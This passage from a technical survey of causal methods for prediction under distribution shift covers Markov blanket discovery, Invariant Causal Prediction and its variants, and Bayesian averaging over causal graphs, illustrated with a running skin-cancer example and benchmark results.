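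In this setting the blanket also includes features that share a hidden cause with Y or with one of its children, and the parents of those features. Li and colleagues prove that a graph learned from the blanket of one variable is reliable only for certain findings about that variable. Arrows between the blanket's other members may be wrong, and the search can miss some real arrows because the variable that would reveal them lies outside the blanket. Their algorithm, LoCaLS, keeps the reliable findings and moves on to other variables. It stops when it has settled every link at Y, when no variables remain, or when none of the remaining variables could lie on a causal path into Y.

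In simulated and benchmark graphs, LoCaLS was more accurate than earlier local methods and needed less computation than searching the whole graph. But because it allows for hidden variables, its conclusions are weaker. In the skin-cancer system, with unlimited data, it would still identify X3 and X4 as effects of Y, but it could establish only that Y does not cause X1 or X2. Each of those could be a parent of Y or could merely share a hidden cause with Y, as W does. The method can therefore confirm which features are dangerous when they shift, but not that the remaining ones are safe.

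### How accurate recent algorithms are

*Hybrid Local Causal Discovery* (Ling, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests how well local methods recover the arrows around a variable, using data drawn from 14 benchmark networks with known graphs. A common problem is that a search around Y lists X1 as a neighbour but a search around X1 does not list Y. Keeping only the links that both searches find improves precision, while keeping those that either finds improves recall. The paper's algorithm, HLCD, keeps the links that either search finds, then removes those that do not improve the fit to the data. The table gives F1 scores with 500 cases for four versions of HLCD and four earlier methods.

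| Network | Variables | Values per variable | Earlier methods | HLCD versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 37 | 2–4 | 0.37–0.50 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Child | 20 | 2–6 | 0.30–0.56 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Barley | 48 | 2–67 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Hailfinder3 | 168 | 2–11 | 0.10–0.32 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Link | 724 | 2–4 | 0.17–0.19* | 0.20–0.24 |
| Pigs | 441 | 3 | 0.43–0.94 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Gene | 801 | 3–5 | 0.70–0.91* | 0.83–0.94 |

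*One earlier method did not finish within 72 hours.

Results differ much more between networks than between algorithms. An analyst with real data seldom knows whether the system resembles Pigs or Barley. More data helped on Barley, but the best HLCD version still scored only 0.57 with 20,000 cases, up from 0.29 with 500.

Scores were lower on real data than on most of the simulated networks. On a data set of 11 proteins and phospholipids measured in human cells, HLCD scored 0.37, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.32. The best earlier method scored 0.42, and four others recovered no correct arrows. Ling and colleagues suggest that the searches missed some of the neighbours needed to determine the arrows' directions, as happens in the skin-cancer system when X2 is missing.

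Finding only the Markov blanket is also difficult. Lee and colleagues used 5,000 cases from four benchmark networks and tested only the ten variables with the most neighbours in each network. Grow-shrink scored 0.34 on Alarm and 0.21 on Barley, while HITON-MB and MMMB each scored about 0.77 on Alarm and 0.33 on Barley. Letting kOMB consider features in pairs raised the Barley score to 0.52, but larger groups lowered it to 0.31 because those tests had too few cases for each combination of values. Testing larger groups also took 336 seconds on Barley, while the older methods took about one second.

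The choice of algorithm sometimes matters less. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) found that IAMB, HITON-MB and two other standard methods performed about equally well with at least 1,000 cases and at most 250 variables.

### Finding the blanket by reweighting the data

Guan, Wu and Kuang (2026), in *Decoupled Causal Discovery*, find the blanket without conditional independence tests. Their method, DCD, weights the cases so that the features become independent of one another in the weighted data. A feature related to Y only through other features then loses its correlation with Y, and the features that stay correlated form the blanket. In the skin-cancer system, the severity score X5 would drop out, and X1 to X4 would stay because the best predictor gives each of those four a coefficient of 1/3.

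The method requires that every combination of feature values be possible and that the reweighting not cancel a real dependence by coincidence. In practice, weights that make the features independent may be concentrated on a few cases, so DCD stops adjusting them when the effective sample size falls too low.

Guan and colleagues simulated systems with 800 cases and fairly strong noise, and used the blankets to rebuild the whole graph. When each variable was a simple function of a weighted sum of its parents, DCD scored an F1 of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.53 with 5, 10 and 20 variables, compared with 0.43, 0.41 and 0.36 for the best competing method in each case. When the noise was weak, a version of the PC algorithm did better.

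Reweighting of this kind comes from research on prediction under shift, and Guan and colleagues prove that the distribution of Y given its blanket is the same however the features are weighted. Their result covers shifts that change how common different feature values are but leave the relation between Y and the features unchanged. A shift in the mechanism of X3 changes that relation, but DCD would still put X3 in the blanket. Their experiments measure how well the method finds the graph, but do not test a predictor built on its output in a new domain.

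## Testing which feature sets stay stable across domains

Data from several training domains can take the place of a causal graph. If the distribution of Y given a feature set S differs between two hospitals, S is not invariant. An analyst can discover this by comparing the hospitals, without knowing which members of S cause Y. Several methods test many feature sets this way, but they differ in what they do with the sets that pass.

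### Invariant Causal Prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), the method most others build on. ICP needs data from at least two domains and a significance level α, such as 5%.

1. For every subset S of the features, including the empty set, test whether Y has the same distribution given S in all the domains. Reject S if the p-value is below α, and otherwise accept it.
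2. Return the features that belong to every accepted set.
3. For each feature, compute a confidence interval for its effect on Y under every accepted set, and report the union of these intervals.

In linear systems, a fast version of the test fits one regression of Y on S to the pooled data. It then compares the residuals across domains, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances.

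With probability at least 1 − α, the returned set contains only parents of Y, provided that the mechanism of Y is the same in every training domain and no hidden variable affects both Y and its parents. Under these conditions, the full set of parents is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test accepts the full set, that set is one of those being intersected, so the intersection contains only parents.

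ICP's guarantee requires only one of its many tests to come out right, so ICP needs no correction for multiple testing. The guarantee doesn't require faithfulness or knowledge of which mechanisms shifted. The domains can come from splitting a single data set, as long as Y does not affect the variable used for the split. A poor split makes ICP less informative but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

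Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, and looked for attributes that predicted a bachelor's degree in the same way in both groups. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of 13 attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only two attributes, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree, had a 90% interval that excluded zero.

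In simulations of 100 linear systems, ICP kept its rate of false parents at or below the guaranteed 5% limit, while every competing method's rate reached 40% or more in some systems. But ICP was the best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 systems, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

### Why the intersection is often too small

With a single domain, the empty set always passes the test, so ICP returns no features. With several domains, its output depends on which mechanisms differ between them. Suppose that two training domains in the skin-cancer system differ only in the mechanism for X1. The eight feature sets that contain X1 are invariant and the other eight are not, so ICP returns the intersection of the invariant sets, {X1}. It leaves out the other parent, X2, because {X1} is invariant without it. X2 has the same distribution in both domains,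 so omitting it adds the same noise to both.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives a formula for ICP's output when the tests make no errors and there are no hidden variables. ICP returns a parent of Y if the parent's own mechanism shifts or if the parent directly affects another cause of Y whose mechanism shifts. If X2 affected X1, ICP would return both parents even if only X1's mechanism shifted. Without that arrow, X2's mechanism must also shift for ICP to return both.

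The output can also be empty when the domains clearly differ. Suppose A affects B, B affects Y, and only the mechanism of A shifts. Then {A} and {B} are both invariant but share no features.

A predictor that uses only features correctly identified as parents of Y can still perform poorly. Regressing Y on X1 gives the predictor X1, with risk 2 in training. In the new domain, where X1, X2 and X3 all shift by t, this predictor does not account for any of the rise in X2, so its risk is 2 + t², which grows without bound as the shift gets larger. For any size of shift, this is six to nine times the risk of the all-feature predictor.

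### Keeping the most predictive accepted set

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run the same kind of test but keep the accepted set with the lowest error on held-out training data, instead of intersecting all the accepted sets. They point out that ICP was designed for finding causes and performs very badly as a predictor. For example, when all the training domains are identical, ICP uses no features, while their method uses all of them.

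The table compares the two methods in the skin-cancer system, assuming the tests make no errors. Each row has different shifts between the training domains, but the new domain is always the one where X1, X2 and X3 shift by t.

| Mechanisms that differ in training | Accepted sets | ICP returns | Risk in new domain | Most predictive accepted set | Risk in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Empty set | 3 + 4t² | All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
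| X1 | 8 | {X1} | 2 + t² | All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| X3 | 8 | Empty set | 3 + 4t² | {X1, X2, X4} | 1/2 |
| X1, X3 | 4 | {X1} | 2 + t² | {X1, X2, X4} | 1/2 |
| X1, X2 | 4 | {X1, X2} | 1 | All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 2 | {X1, X2} | 1 | {X1, X2, X4} | 1/2 |

ICP can identify the parents only if they shift across the training domains, because only those shifts show that the parents are indispensable. Choosing the most predictive accepted set instead requires shifts in the unstable children, which are the only evidence that those children are unsafe to use. If X3 shifts in training, this second method finds the stable blanket even if neither parent has shifted. If X3 doesn't shift, the method returns the all-feature predictor, and having several training domains gives no protection against a later shift in X3.

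Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested their feature-selection method in simulations. When no mechanism differed between the training domains, the method always selected every feature. When the non-causal features did shift, it excluded them in a large share of runs. With three causes, three other features and 4,000 cases per domain, it predicted as well as a regression on the true causes once it had more than five training domains.

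### Ancestors and minimum error

Two later methods are designed to recover more causes than ICP does. Invariant ancestry search (Mogensen and colleagues) looks for *minimally invariant* sets, which are invariant sets with no invariant proper subset, and returns their union. When the tests are correct, every feature in the union is an ancestor of Y, meaning a direct or indirect cause. If there are no hidden variables, the union also includes every feature ICP finds and is itself invariant. In the example where A affects B and B affects Y, invariant ancestry search returns {A, B}, while ICP returns the empty set.

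Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, add a condition on prediction error, because no set without descendants of Y predicts Y better than its parents do. Their method, MMSE-ICP, goes through the sets from smallest to largest, skips any set that contains an already accepted one, and returns the accepted set with the lowest error. In the same example, it compares {A} with {B} and returns {B}, the true parent. If all tests are correct, it finds all the parents whenever each is downstream of some shift, so a single shift in a common cause of the parents is enough.

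Neither method lowers the risk in the skin-cancer system when only X1 shifts in training. {X1} is the only minimally invariant set, so both methods return it and the risk stays at 2 + t². The condition for MMSE-ICP fails because X2 isn't downstream of any shift.

### Weak tests and false acceptance

The results above assume tests that make no errors. In practice, a test accepts a set when it finds no clear difference between the domains, which may be because there were too few cases. The consequences of wrongly accepting a set depend on how a method uses the accepted sets.

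When ICP accepts a set that is not invariant, its output can become less informative but remains valid. Suppose two training domains have 100 cases each, and X1 is higher in one of them by one standard deviation of its noise. The symptoms {X3, X4} are not an invariant set, but they predict Y so well that the average of Y given both symptoms differs between the domains by only 1/7. A test at the 5% level detects this difference about a third of the time. Otherwise it accepts {X3, X4}, which shares no feature with {X1}, so the intersection is usually empty. Rejecting {X3, X4} with 80% probability would take about 350 cases per domain.

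Invariant ancestry search takes the union of the minimal accepted sets, so wrongly accepting an unstable set can add features that are not causes. If the test accepts {X3, X4} but rejects each symptom alone and the empty set, the method returns both symptoms as ancestors of Y. Its guarantee therefore requires a test that reliably rejects unstable sets, a stronger requirement than ICP's.

Choosing the most predictive accepted set is also vulnerable, because unstable features often predict well in training. Suppose X3 is the only feature whose mechanism differs between the two domains, by half a standard deviation of its noise. With 100 cases per domain, a 5% test accepts the set of all four features about half the time. That set has the lowest training risk, so the method will then usually select it, and its predictions will fail if X3's mechanism shifts much further in the new domain. The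 significance level limits the chance of rejecting a truly invariant set, but not the chance of accepting one that isn't invariant.

Raising the significance level makes the test stricter only until it rejects every feature set. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that their method then falls back on the set with the largest p-value. At a level of zero, it accepts every set and uses all the features.

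Yeast data show the effect of false acceptance on real measurements. The data cover the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The researchers treated the unmodified samples and the deletion strains as two domains. When they tested whether a gene was a cause, they left out the strain that lacked it. They counted a predicted effect as correct if deleting the first gene moved the second gene's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range. About 9% of random gene pairs meet this criterion.

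| Method | Predicted pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ICP | 8 | 6 |
| Invariant ancestry search | 23 | 7 |
| fastICP, a faster relative of MMSE-ICP | 30 | 20 |

Invariant ancestry search made nearly three times as many predictions as ICP but got only one more right. When Mogensen and colleagues demanded much stronger evidence that the domains affected the second gene, more than 80% of the predictions were correct, but there were at most five of them. ICP's results also depended on its settings. Peters and colleagues discarded any gene for which no feature set fitted well, and when they relaxed that rule, the share of correct predictions fell from 6 out of 8 to 9 out of 21. The fastICP row counts only that method's 30 most confident predictions. With fewer than eight predictions, fastICP did about as well as ICP. All these figures measure how well the methods find causes, not how well the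 resulting predictors would do in a new domain.

### The cost of testing every subset

A set of d features has 2^d subsets, so each extra feature doubles the work. In Nguyen and Sabuncu's timings, with 1,000 cases, ICP took 0.06 seconds for 6 features, 30 seconds for 15 and about half an hour for 21. At that rate, 30 features would take more than ten days.

Peters and colleagues suggest several shortcuts:

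- Stop as soon as the test accepts the empty set, or two sets with no common member, because the intersection is then certain to be empty.
- Test only sets up to some maximum size, if the analyst is willing to assume that Y has few parents.
- First select the features that help predict Y in the pooled data, then test only subsets of those. If this selection misses a parent with probability at most α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

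Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tried a greedy search, which adds or removes one feature at a time. It handled 30 features in 1.2 seconds but has no theoretical guarantee. fastICP starts from the full set and removes one or two features at a time until the rest pass the test. It then prunes that set, keeping the set invariant and its error as low as possible. fastICP took 0.39 seconds for 21 features.

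Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty feature set has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two domains. This holds even when the model is linear and all the covariances are known exactly, so that there is no sampling error. No algorithm can therefore answer the question in polynomial time for every system unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

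The proof converts 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about invariant sets. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Gu and colleagues build a system with seven features for each condition, one for each way to satisfy it, plus one extra feature. They choose the covariances so that a set is invariant only if it includes exactly one way to satisfy each condition and no two of these ways conflict. So an invariant set exists only if all the conditions can be satisfied together.

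The problem stays hard (under a slightly weaker notion of hardness) even when at most one non-empty set is invariant, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many invariant sets to choose from. It is also hard when the features are uncorrelated in one of the domains, and when the aim is only to get close to an invariant predictor. This last result separates the problem from ordinary feature selection, where finding the best small set of features can also be NP-hard, but fast methods such as the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, still predict reasonably well.

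The hardness result is about the worst case, and real systems may be easier. Gu and colleagues show that testing each feature separately is enough if the invariant features are uncorrelated with one another in every domain, which takes d tests instead of 2^d. They then propose a regression that penalises each feature according to how much its relationship with Y varies across domains. With no penalty, the regression gives the all-feature predictor, and under suitable conditions a large enough penalty gives the invariant predictor. Another setting controls how many features the method examines together. Increasing it relaxes the assumption of uncorrelated features but takes more computation.

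### What a passed test says about a new domain

Even a perfect test covers only the domains in the data. In the table of training shifts, X4 never shifts, so the most predictive accepted set always includes it. If X4 also shifts by t in the new domain, the risk of {X1, X2, X4} rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + t²/4, and beyond t = 1.41 the two parents alone predict better. More training domains help only if they include shifts in the mechanisms that will shift later.

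Predicting from the parents is safe under such shifts, but a set can pass the test without being the parent set. When only X1 shifts in training, the parent set {X1, X2} is one of eight accepted sets, and the test results don't distinguish it from the others.

A feature that fails a stability test may still be safe to use in the new domain. Gu and colleagues describe a classifier that separates cows from camels. In one training domain 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in another 70% do. An invariant predictor ignores the background because the link between background and animal differs across the domains. But the background would help in any new domain where more than half of the animals stand on their usual one.

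A test can also reject the parents of Y if the mechanism of Y differs between the training domains or if a hidden variable affects both Y and its parents. If it rejects every other set too, ICP returns nothing, which is uninformative but not wrong. If it accepts some other set, the output may include features that are not parents, although Peters and colleagues show that under further assumptions these are still ancestors of Y. When the mechanism of Y may have changed in a few domains, they suggest accepting any set that is stable across all but that many domains.

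Methods based on invariance often do worse on realistic benchmarks than a model trained on all features. Kostin and colleagues explain that the training domains usually don't determine which feature sets are invariant, and that the invariant sets may predict weakly. An analyst left with several accepted sets can average their predictions or compare them on a few labelled cases from the new domain, instead of picking one set from the training data alone.

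## Averaging predictions over possible graphs

When the data leave several causal graphs possible, an analyst can give each graph a probability, work out what each one predicts, and average the predictions using the probabilities as weights. Statisticians call this *Bayesian model averaging*. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Give every candidate graph G a prior probability P(G). It can be equal for all graphs, or lower for graphs that experts find implausible.
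2. For each graph, compute the *marginal likelihood* P(D | G). This is the probability of the training data D under G, averaged over all the slopes and noise variances that the analyst considers possible.
3. Multiply P(G) by P(D | G) and divide by the sum of these products over all graphs. The result is the graph posterior P(G | D).
4. Work out each graph's prediction, multiply it by P(G | D), and add up the results.

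An unnecessary arrow lowers the marginal likelihood, because most values of the extra slope fit the data badly. In large samples, the marginal likelihood falls by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, a graph with one unnecessary arrow is therefore about 30 times less probable than the same graph without it.

*Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation and its Approximation* (2021) shows that, for estimating a causal effect, the weighted average of the models' estimates has the smallest expected squared error. The same reasoning applies to predicting Y if step 4 uses the right predictions.

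### Equivalent graphs disagree only after a shift

The three equivalent graphs X1 → Y → X2, X1 ← Y → X2 and X1 ← Y ← X2 all give the prediction (X1 + X2)/2, so averaging over them with any weights doesn't change it. Averaging P(Y | X) over an equivalence class produces the all-feature predictor. Averaging over graphs from different classes can change the prediction, because those graphs differ in which features carry information about Y, but this mainly protects against sampling error.

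An experiment by Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, shows the same thing. Their neural network predicts outcomes with or without the true causal graph as an input. On simulated data sets of 1,024 cases, the graph made almost no difference to ordinary predictions. The mean squared error was 0.538 with the graph and 0.537 without it. For predictions of outcomes after someone changes a treatment, the graph reduced the error from 0.765 to 0.739.

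To predict under shift, the analyst must therefore average each graph's prediction for the new domain. Suppose the mean in X2's own equation rises by t. If X2 is an effect of Y, as in the first two graphs, the best prediction becomes (X1 + X2 − t)/2, because the extra t in X2 is unrelated to Y. If X2 is a cause of Y, the best prediction is still (X1 + X2)/2. With equal weights on the three graphs, the average is (X1 + X2)/2 − t/3.

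In this system, unlabelled cases from the new domain can improve the weights. The mean of X1 rises by t/3 if X2 causes Y and stays the same otherwise. If only the mechanism of X2 has shifted, we can tell whether X2 causes Y by checking the mean of X1 in enough cases from the new domain.

### One feature that may be a cause or an effect

With a single feature, unlabelled cases no longer help. Suppose X → Y has probability p and Y → X has probability 1 − p. In the training domain, both variables have mean 0, X has variance 1, and the regression of Y on X has slope β and residual variance σ². With normal noise, both graphs fit these data equally well. In the new domain, the intercept in X's equation has shifted by t. The analyst knows the size of the shift and considers either direction equally likely.

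Consider a predictor bX, where the analyst chooses the slope b.

- If X → Y, then Y moves with X and still equals βX plus noise. The average of X² is now 1 + t², so the risk is σ² + (β − b)²(1 + t²).
- If Y → X, then Y stays where it was and equals β(X − t) plus noise. The predictor's error is (β − b)(X − t) − bt plus noise, and the risk is σ² + (β − b)² + b²t².

Weighting these risks by p and 1 − p gives the expected risk:

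σ² + (β − b)²(1 + pt²) + (1 − p)b²t²

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives (β − b)(1 + pt²) = (1 − p)bt², so the best slope is

b = β(1 + pt²)/(1 + t²).

With no shift, the best slope is β, the slope of the all-feature predictor. As the shift grows, the best slope falls towards pβ. Substituting the best slope into the expected risk gives σ² + β²(1 − p)t²(1 + pt²)/(1 + t²). For large shifts, the second term grows like p(1 − p)β²t², so averaging slows the growth of the error but does not stop it.

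The analyst can easily learn the direction of the shift from the mean of X in the new domain, and can then correct the intercept as well. The right prediction is βX under X → Y and βX − βt under Y → X, so the average is βX − (1 − p)βt. Its expected risk is σ² + p(1 − p)β²t², which still grows with t². More unlabelled cases can't reduce this risk, because both graphs imply the same distribution of X in the new domain. A few labelled cases could, because the mean of Y moves by βt under X → Y and stays the same under Y → X.

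The table gives the expected risk above σ², in units of β², when p = 0.6.

| Shift t | Best slope | Risk with slope β | Risk with slope 0 | Risk with best slope | Risk with slope β and corrected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | β | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80β | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.68β | 1.60 | 3.40 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.62β | 10.00 | 16.00 | 6.15 | 6.00 |

Someone who commits to X → Y would choose slope β, while slope 0 is the parent predictor for Y → X. Averaging has lower error than both at every non-zero shift, but its error is still large at t = 5.

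### Approximating the graph posterior

There are 25 possible causal graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Listing every graph soon becomes impossible, so researchers approximate the posterior over graphs.

The oldest approach is to sample graphs. A sampler repeatedly proposes a small change to a graph, such as adding, deleting or reversing an arrow. It accepts the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two graphs' posterior probabilities, in which the sum over all graphs cancels. After a long run, the sampler has visited each graph roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, explain that such samplers explore graphs slowly. Every proposal also needs a marginal likelihood, which takes a lot of computation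 outside simple models.

Other methods work with causal orderings, which list causes before their effects. Ten variables have only 3.6 million orderings, and no graph built from an ordering can contain a cycle. However, a uniform prior over orderings is not uniform over graphs. The chain X1 → Y → X2 fits one ordering, while X1 ← Y → X2 fits two, so the second graph gets twice the prior weight. Observational data cannot correct this because the two graphs are Markov equivalent.

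*DiBS* (2021) replaces the search over graphs with a search over continuous quantities. According to *Trust Your $\nabla$* (2022), it gives each variable two lists of numbers, one for its role as a cause and one for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j depends on how well i's cause list matches j's effect list, and the prior penalises cycles. An optimiser can adjust these numbers gradually, unlike arrows, which are either present or absent.

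In the thesis *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu (2024) trains a neural network to build graphs piece by piece. The training condition is that the flow of probability into each partial graph equals the flow out of it. When this condition holds throughout, the probability of finishing with a particular graph is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood.

Some networks output a separate probability for each possible arrow, which loses information about which arrows occur together. In the chain's equivalence class, with equal weights, X1 → Y and X2 → Y each have probability 1/3. Drawing the two arrows independently would produce X1 → Y ← X2 one time in nine, although the data rule that graph out. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem in their own model, where sampling graphs from the arrow probabilities identified indirect causes much less accurately than training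 the network to predict them directly.

### Networks that output the averaged prediction

Dhir and colleagues train a network, MACE-TNP, to predict the results of interventions from ordinary data without computing a posterior over graphs. They generate many artificial systems from a prior over graphs and mechanisms, and simulate both ordinary data and interventions in each system to train the network. With enough training, the best output the network can learn is the averaged prediction. The prior affects this average through the choice of artificial systems.

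On simulated systems of 20 to 40 variables, MACE-TNP assigned higher probability to the true outcomes than any competing method did. The two competitors that sample graphs and average over them ranked just above the method that uses a single estimated graph, which came last by a wide margin. That gap may overstate the benefit of averaging, because the single-graph method also uses a different procedure to find graphs. On real protein measurements, MACE-TNP performed about as well as DECI, a method that learns a distribution over graphs. MACE-TNP did worse when the mechanisms in the test data were of a different type from those in its training data.

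*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) applies the same idea to counterfactual questions, which are about what one individual's outcome would have been if a variable had taken another value. In one test, a treatment T, a covariate X and the outcome Y each have variance 1, and every pair has correlation 1/2. Six graphs, one for each ordering of the three variables, reproduce this distribution exactly. The paper uses a prior that treats the orderings alike, so each graph has probability 1/6 however much data is collected.

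The six graphs disagree about what happens to Y when T rises by one unit:

- In the three graphs where T comes after Y, nothing happens.
- In the two where T comes first, Y rises by 1/2.
- In the one with the ordering X, T, Y, Y rises by 1/3.

The average rise is 2/9, which is not the effect in any of the graphs. CAFE outputs a full distribution, so a user can see that the most probable effect is zero. The mean of this distribution differed from the exact posterior mean by 0.46 (root-mean-square error) with 50 cases and by 0.09 with 1,000 cases. The exact posterior does not narrow as the data grow, because the six graphs remain indistinguishable.

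CAFE had the lowest error of eight methods on six of seven simulated benchmarks where the data do determine the graph. On a simulated production line with 53 recorded variables, it took 0.12 seconds, while DiBS took about 13 hours. The production line has hidden variables, which CAFE's theory excludes, but CAFE's predictions of whether a part would have passed inspection were still correct in 98% of cases at one pressing force and 100% at another.

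Both papers test interventions that set one variable to a chosen value. Predicting in a new domain is different because its mechanisms may shift by unknown amounts and the predictor sees the shifted features. Averaging over graphs applies there too, but these results don't measure how well it works in that setting.

### When averaging beats choosing one graph

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) compares averaging over possible graphs with choosing the most probable one. In the main example, a government agency finds that people who took part in job training are more often employed. Training may improve employment, or people with better prospects may seek out training. If the first explanation has a probability of 60%, common practice is to treat it as certain.

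Kaptein identifies three conditions under which averaging pays:

- Neither graph is close to certain.
- The graphs call for clearly different actions.
- The loss is sensitive to the difference between those actions.

For squared error, one formula covers all three. Suppose the best actions under the two graphs are Δ apart, and the more probable graph has probability p. Compared with taking the best action under the true graph, choosing the more probable graph's action adds (1 − p)Δ² to the expected squared error, while taking the probability-weighted average of the two actions adds p(1 − p)Δ². Averaging therefore reduces the expected error by (1 − p)²Δ², which is 0.25Δ² at p = 0.5, 0.16Δ² at p = 0.6 and only 0.01Δ² at p = 0.9. In the one-feature example with a corrected intercept, Δ is βt.

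Kaptein also states a general lower bound on the saving, proportional to Δ and to the probability of choosing the wrong graph. This bound cannot hold for every loss function the paper allows. If the loss is the distance from the best action, the expected loss is lowest at the more probable graph's best action. Averaging the losses then leads to the same decision as choosing the more probable graph, so the saving is zero.

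The simulations cover 6,400 runs with two variables, where X causes Y in half the runs and Y causes X in the other half. Kaptein estimates the probability of each direction by resampling the data and counting how often a discovery method favours it. Averaging predictions over the two directions reduced the loss by a mean of 0.103. The reduction was 0.144 with a discovery method suited to the simulated data and 0.062 with a cruder one. The reduction shrank by about 0.05 as the sample grew from 10 to 500 cases, because larger samples made the direction clearer. Individual runs varied by more than the average gain. All the simulated systems had non-linear effects or uneven noise, which reveal the direction given enough data, so the simulations do not cover systems where the direction stays unknown even with plenty of data.

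### What the argument for averaging assumes

Kaptein proves that averaging minimises the expected loss if the candidate graphs include the true one and the analyst's prior matches the process that produced it. Predicting in a new domain also requires knowing the shift.

Averaging assumes that the true graph is among the candidates. Dhir and colleagues and Han and colleagues both assume that there are no hidden common causes. In the one-feature example, let γ be the true effect of X on Y. When X moves by t, Y moves by γt, and the right prediction is βX − (β − γ)t. The two graphs allow only γ = β and γ = 0, but a hidden cause can make γ anything. Averaging replaces γ with pβ, where p is the weight on the graph with γ = β. If γ is in fact β/2 and p = 0.6, the average misses by only 0.1βt, less than either graph alone. But if X lowers Y and the hidden cause masks this, so that γ = −β, the average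 misses by 1.6βt, and no weighting of the two graphs could miss by less than βt.

One remedy is to put a prior on γ. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, do this in a linear model with separate terms for the causal effect and the hidden cause, and use unlabelled features from the new domain to adjust the predictions. With one feature and one training domain, the data determine γ only if the feature's mean is not zero. The model has no intercept, so the mean of Y must equal γ times the mean of X. As the mean of X approaches zero, the data constrain γ less, and its posterior approaches the prior. In simulations, the prediction intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should. This calibration depends on the real system having no intercept, and in many data sets the zero point of a feature is arbitrary.

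Averaging assumes that the posterior probabilities are calibrated, so that graphs given a probability of 60% are right 60% of the time. The data cannot test this within an equivalence class, because the graphs' relative weights come entirely from the prior. Approximating the posterior adds further error. Dhir and colleagues note that methods which fit a simple distribution to the posterior work poorly when it has several separate peaks, which is common in causal discovery.

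Averaging can beat choosing the favoured graph even when the analyst's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose an analyst gives the favoured graph probability p when its real probability is q. Under squared error, averaging adds [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²]Δ² to the expected error, and choosing the favoured graph adds (1 − q)Δ². Averaging is worse only if q is greater than (1 + p)/2, so an analyst who says 60% loses by averaging only if the favoured graph is right more than 80% of the time. Kaptein suggests that overconfident probabilities could make averaging worse than a robust way of choosing one graph, but only underconfidence can make it worse than choosing the analyst's own favourite. Analysts who distrust any prior over graphs can instead weight each feature set by how stable its predictions are across training domains.

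Averaging over graphs makes sense if the average loss is what matters, but a hospital that installs one model faces one true graph, and the averaged model can predict poorly for it. In the one-feature example with p = 0.6 and t = 2, the best slope is 0.68β. If X causes Y, the risk above σ² is 0.51β², compared with zero for slope β. If Y causes X, it is 1.95β², compared with 4β² for slope β. Averaging roughly halves the larger loss, but the remaining risk still grows without limit as t increases. Someone who can't accept this may prefer a predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over the possible graphs.

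Averaging the actions recommended under each graph can also fail if the loss has a threshold. In Kaptein's example, any action with too small an effect incurs a large fixed loss, and the two graphs imply effects of opposite sign. The average action is then close to zero and incurs the large loss under both graphs. Choosing the action with the lowest average loss across the graphs would avoid this. The two procedures give the same answer under squared error, but not in general.

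If t varies across possible new domains and the analyst knows the odds of its different values, the same formula gives the best slope, with t² replaced by its average. A wrong guess about t often adds little risk. For example, with p = 0.6, an analyst who expects t = 1 chooses slope 0.80β. If t turns out to be 5, the risk above σ² is 7.04β², compared with 6.15β² for the best slope and 10β² for slope β.

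Being wrong about which mechanism shifted is more harmful. Suppose Y causes X, and the mean of X rose because Y rose. The uncorrected prediction βX is then already too low, and subtracting (1 − p)βt lowers it further. The mean of X alone is not enough to tell whether this has happened.

### Averaging over neural networks

Bayesian model averaging's reputation for robustness to shift comes largely from its use in neural networks. Those methods average predictions over many sets of network weights (the numbers learned in training), weighted by their probability, rather than over causal graphs.

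Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, showed that averaging predictions accurately over possible models can make them worse. They compared a near-exact average with a single network, fitted in the usual way, at classifying small photographs. The average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images it got 44% right and the single network got 69%.

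The cause is weights that the training data don't constrain. In a standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. The weights on those pixels never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary fitting pushes them to zero because it penalises large weights. The Bayesian average includes networks with random values for them. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero, those random weights make the predictions worse. The same problem arises whenever a combination of inputs is constant in training and varies later.

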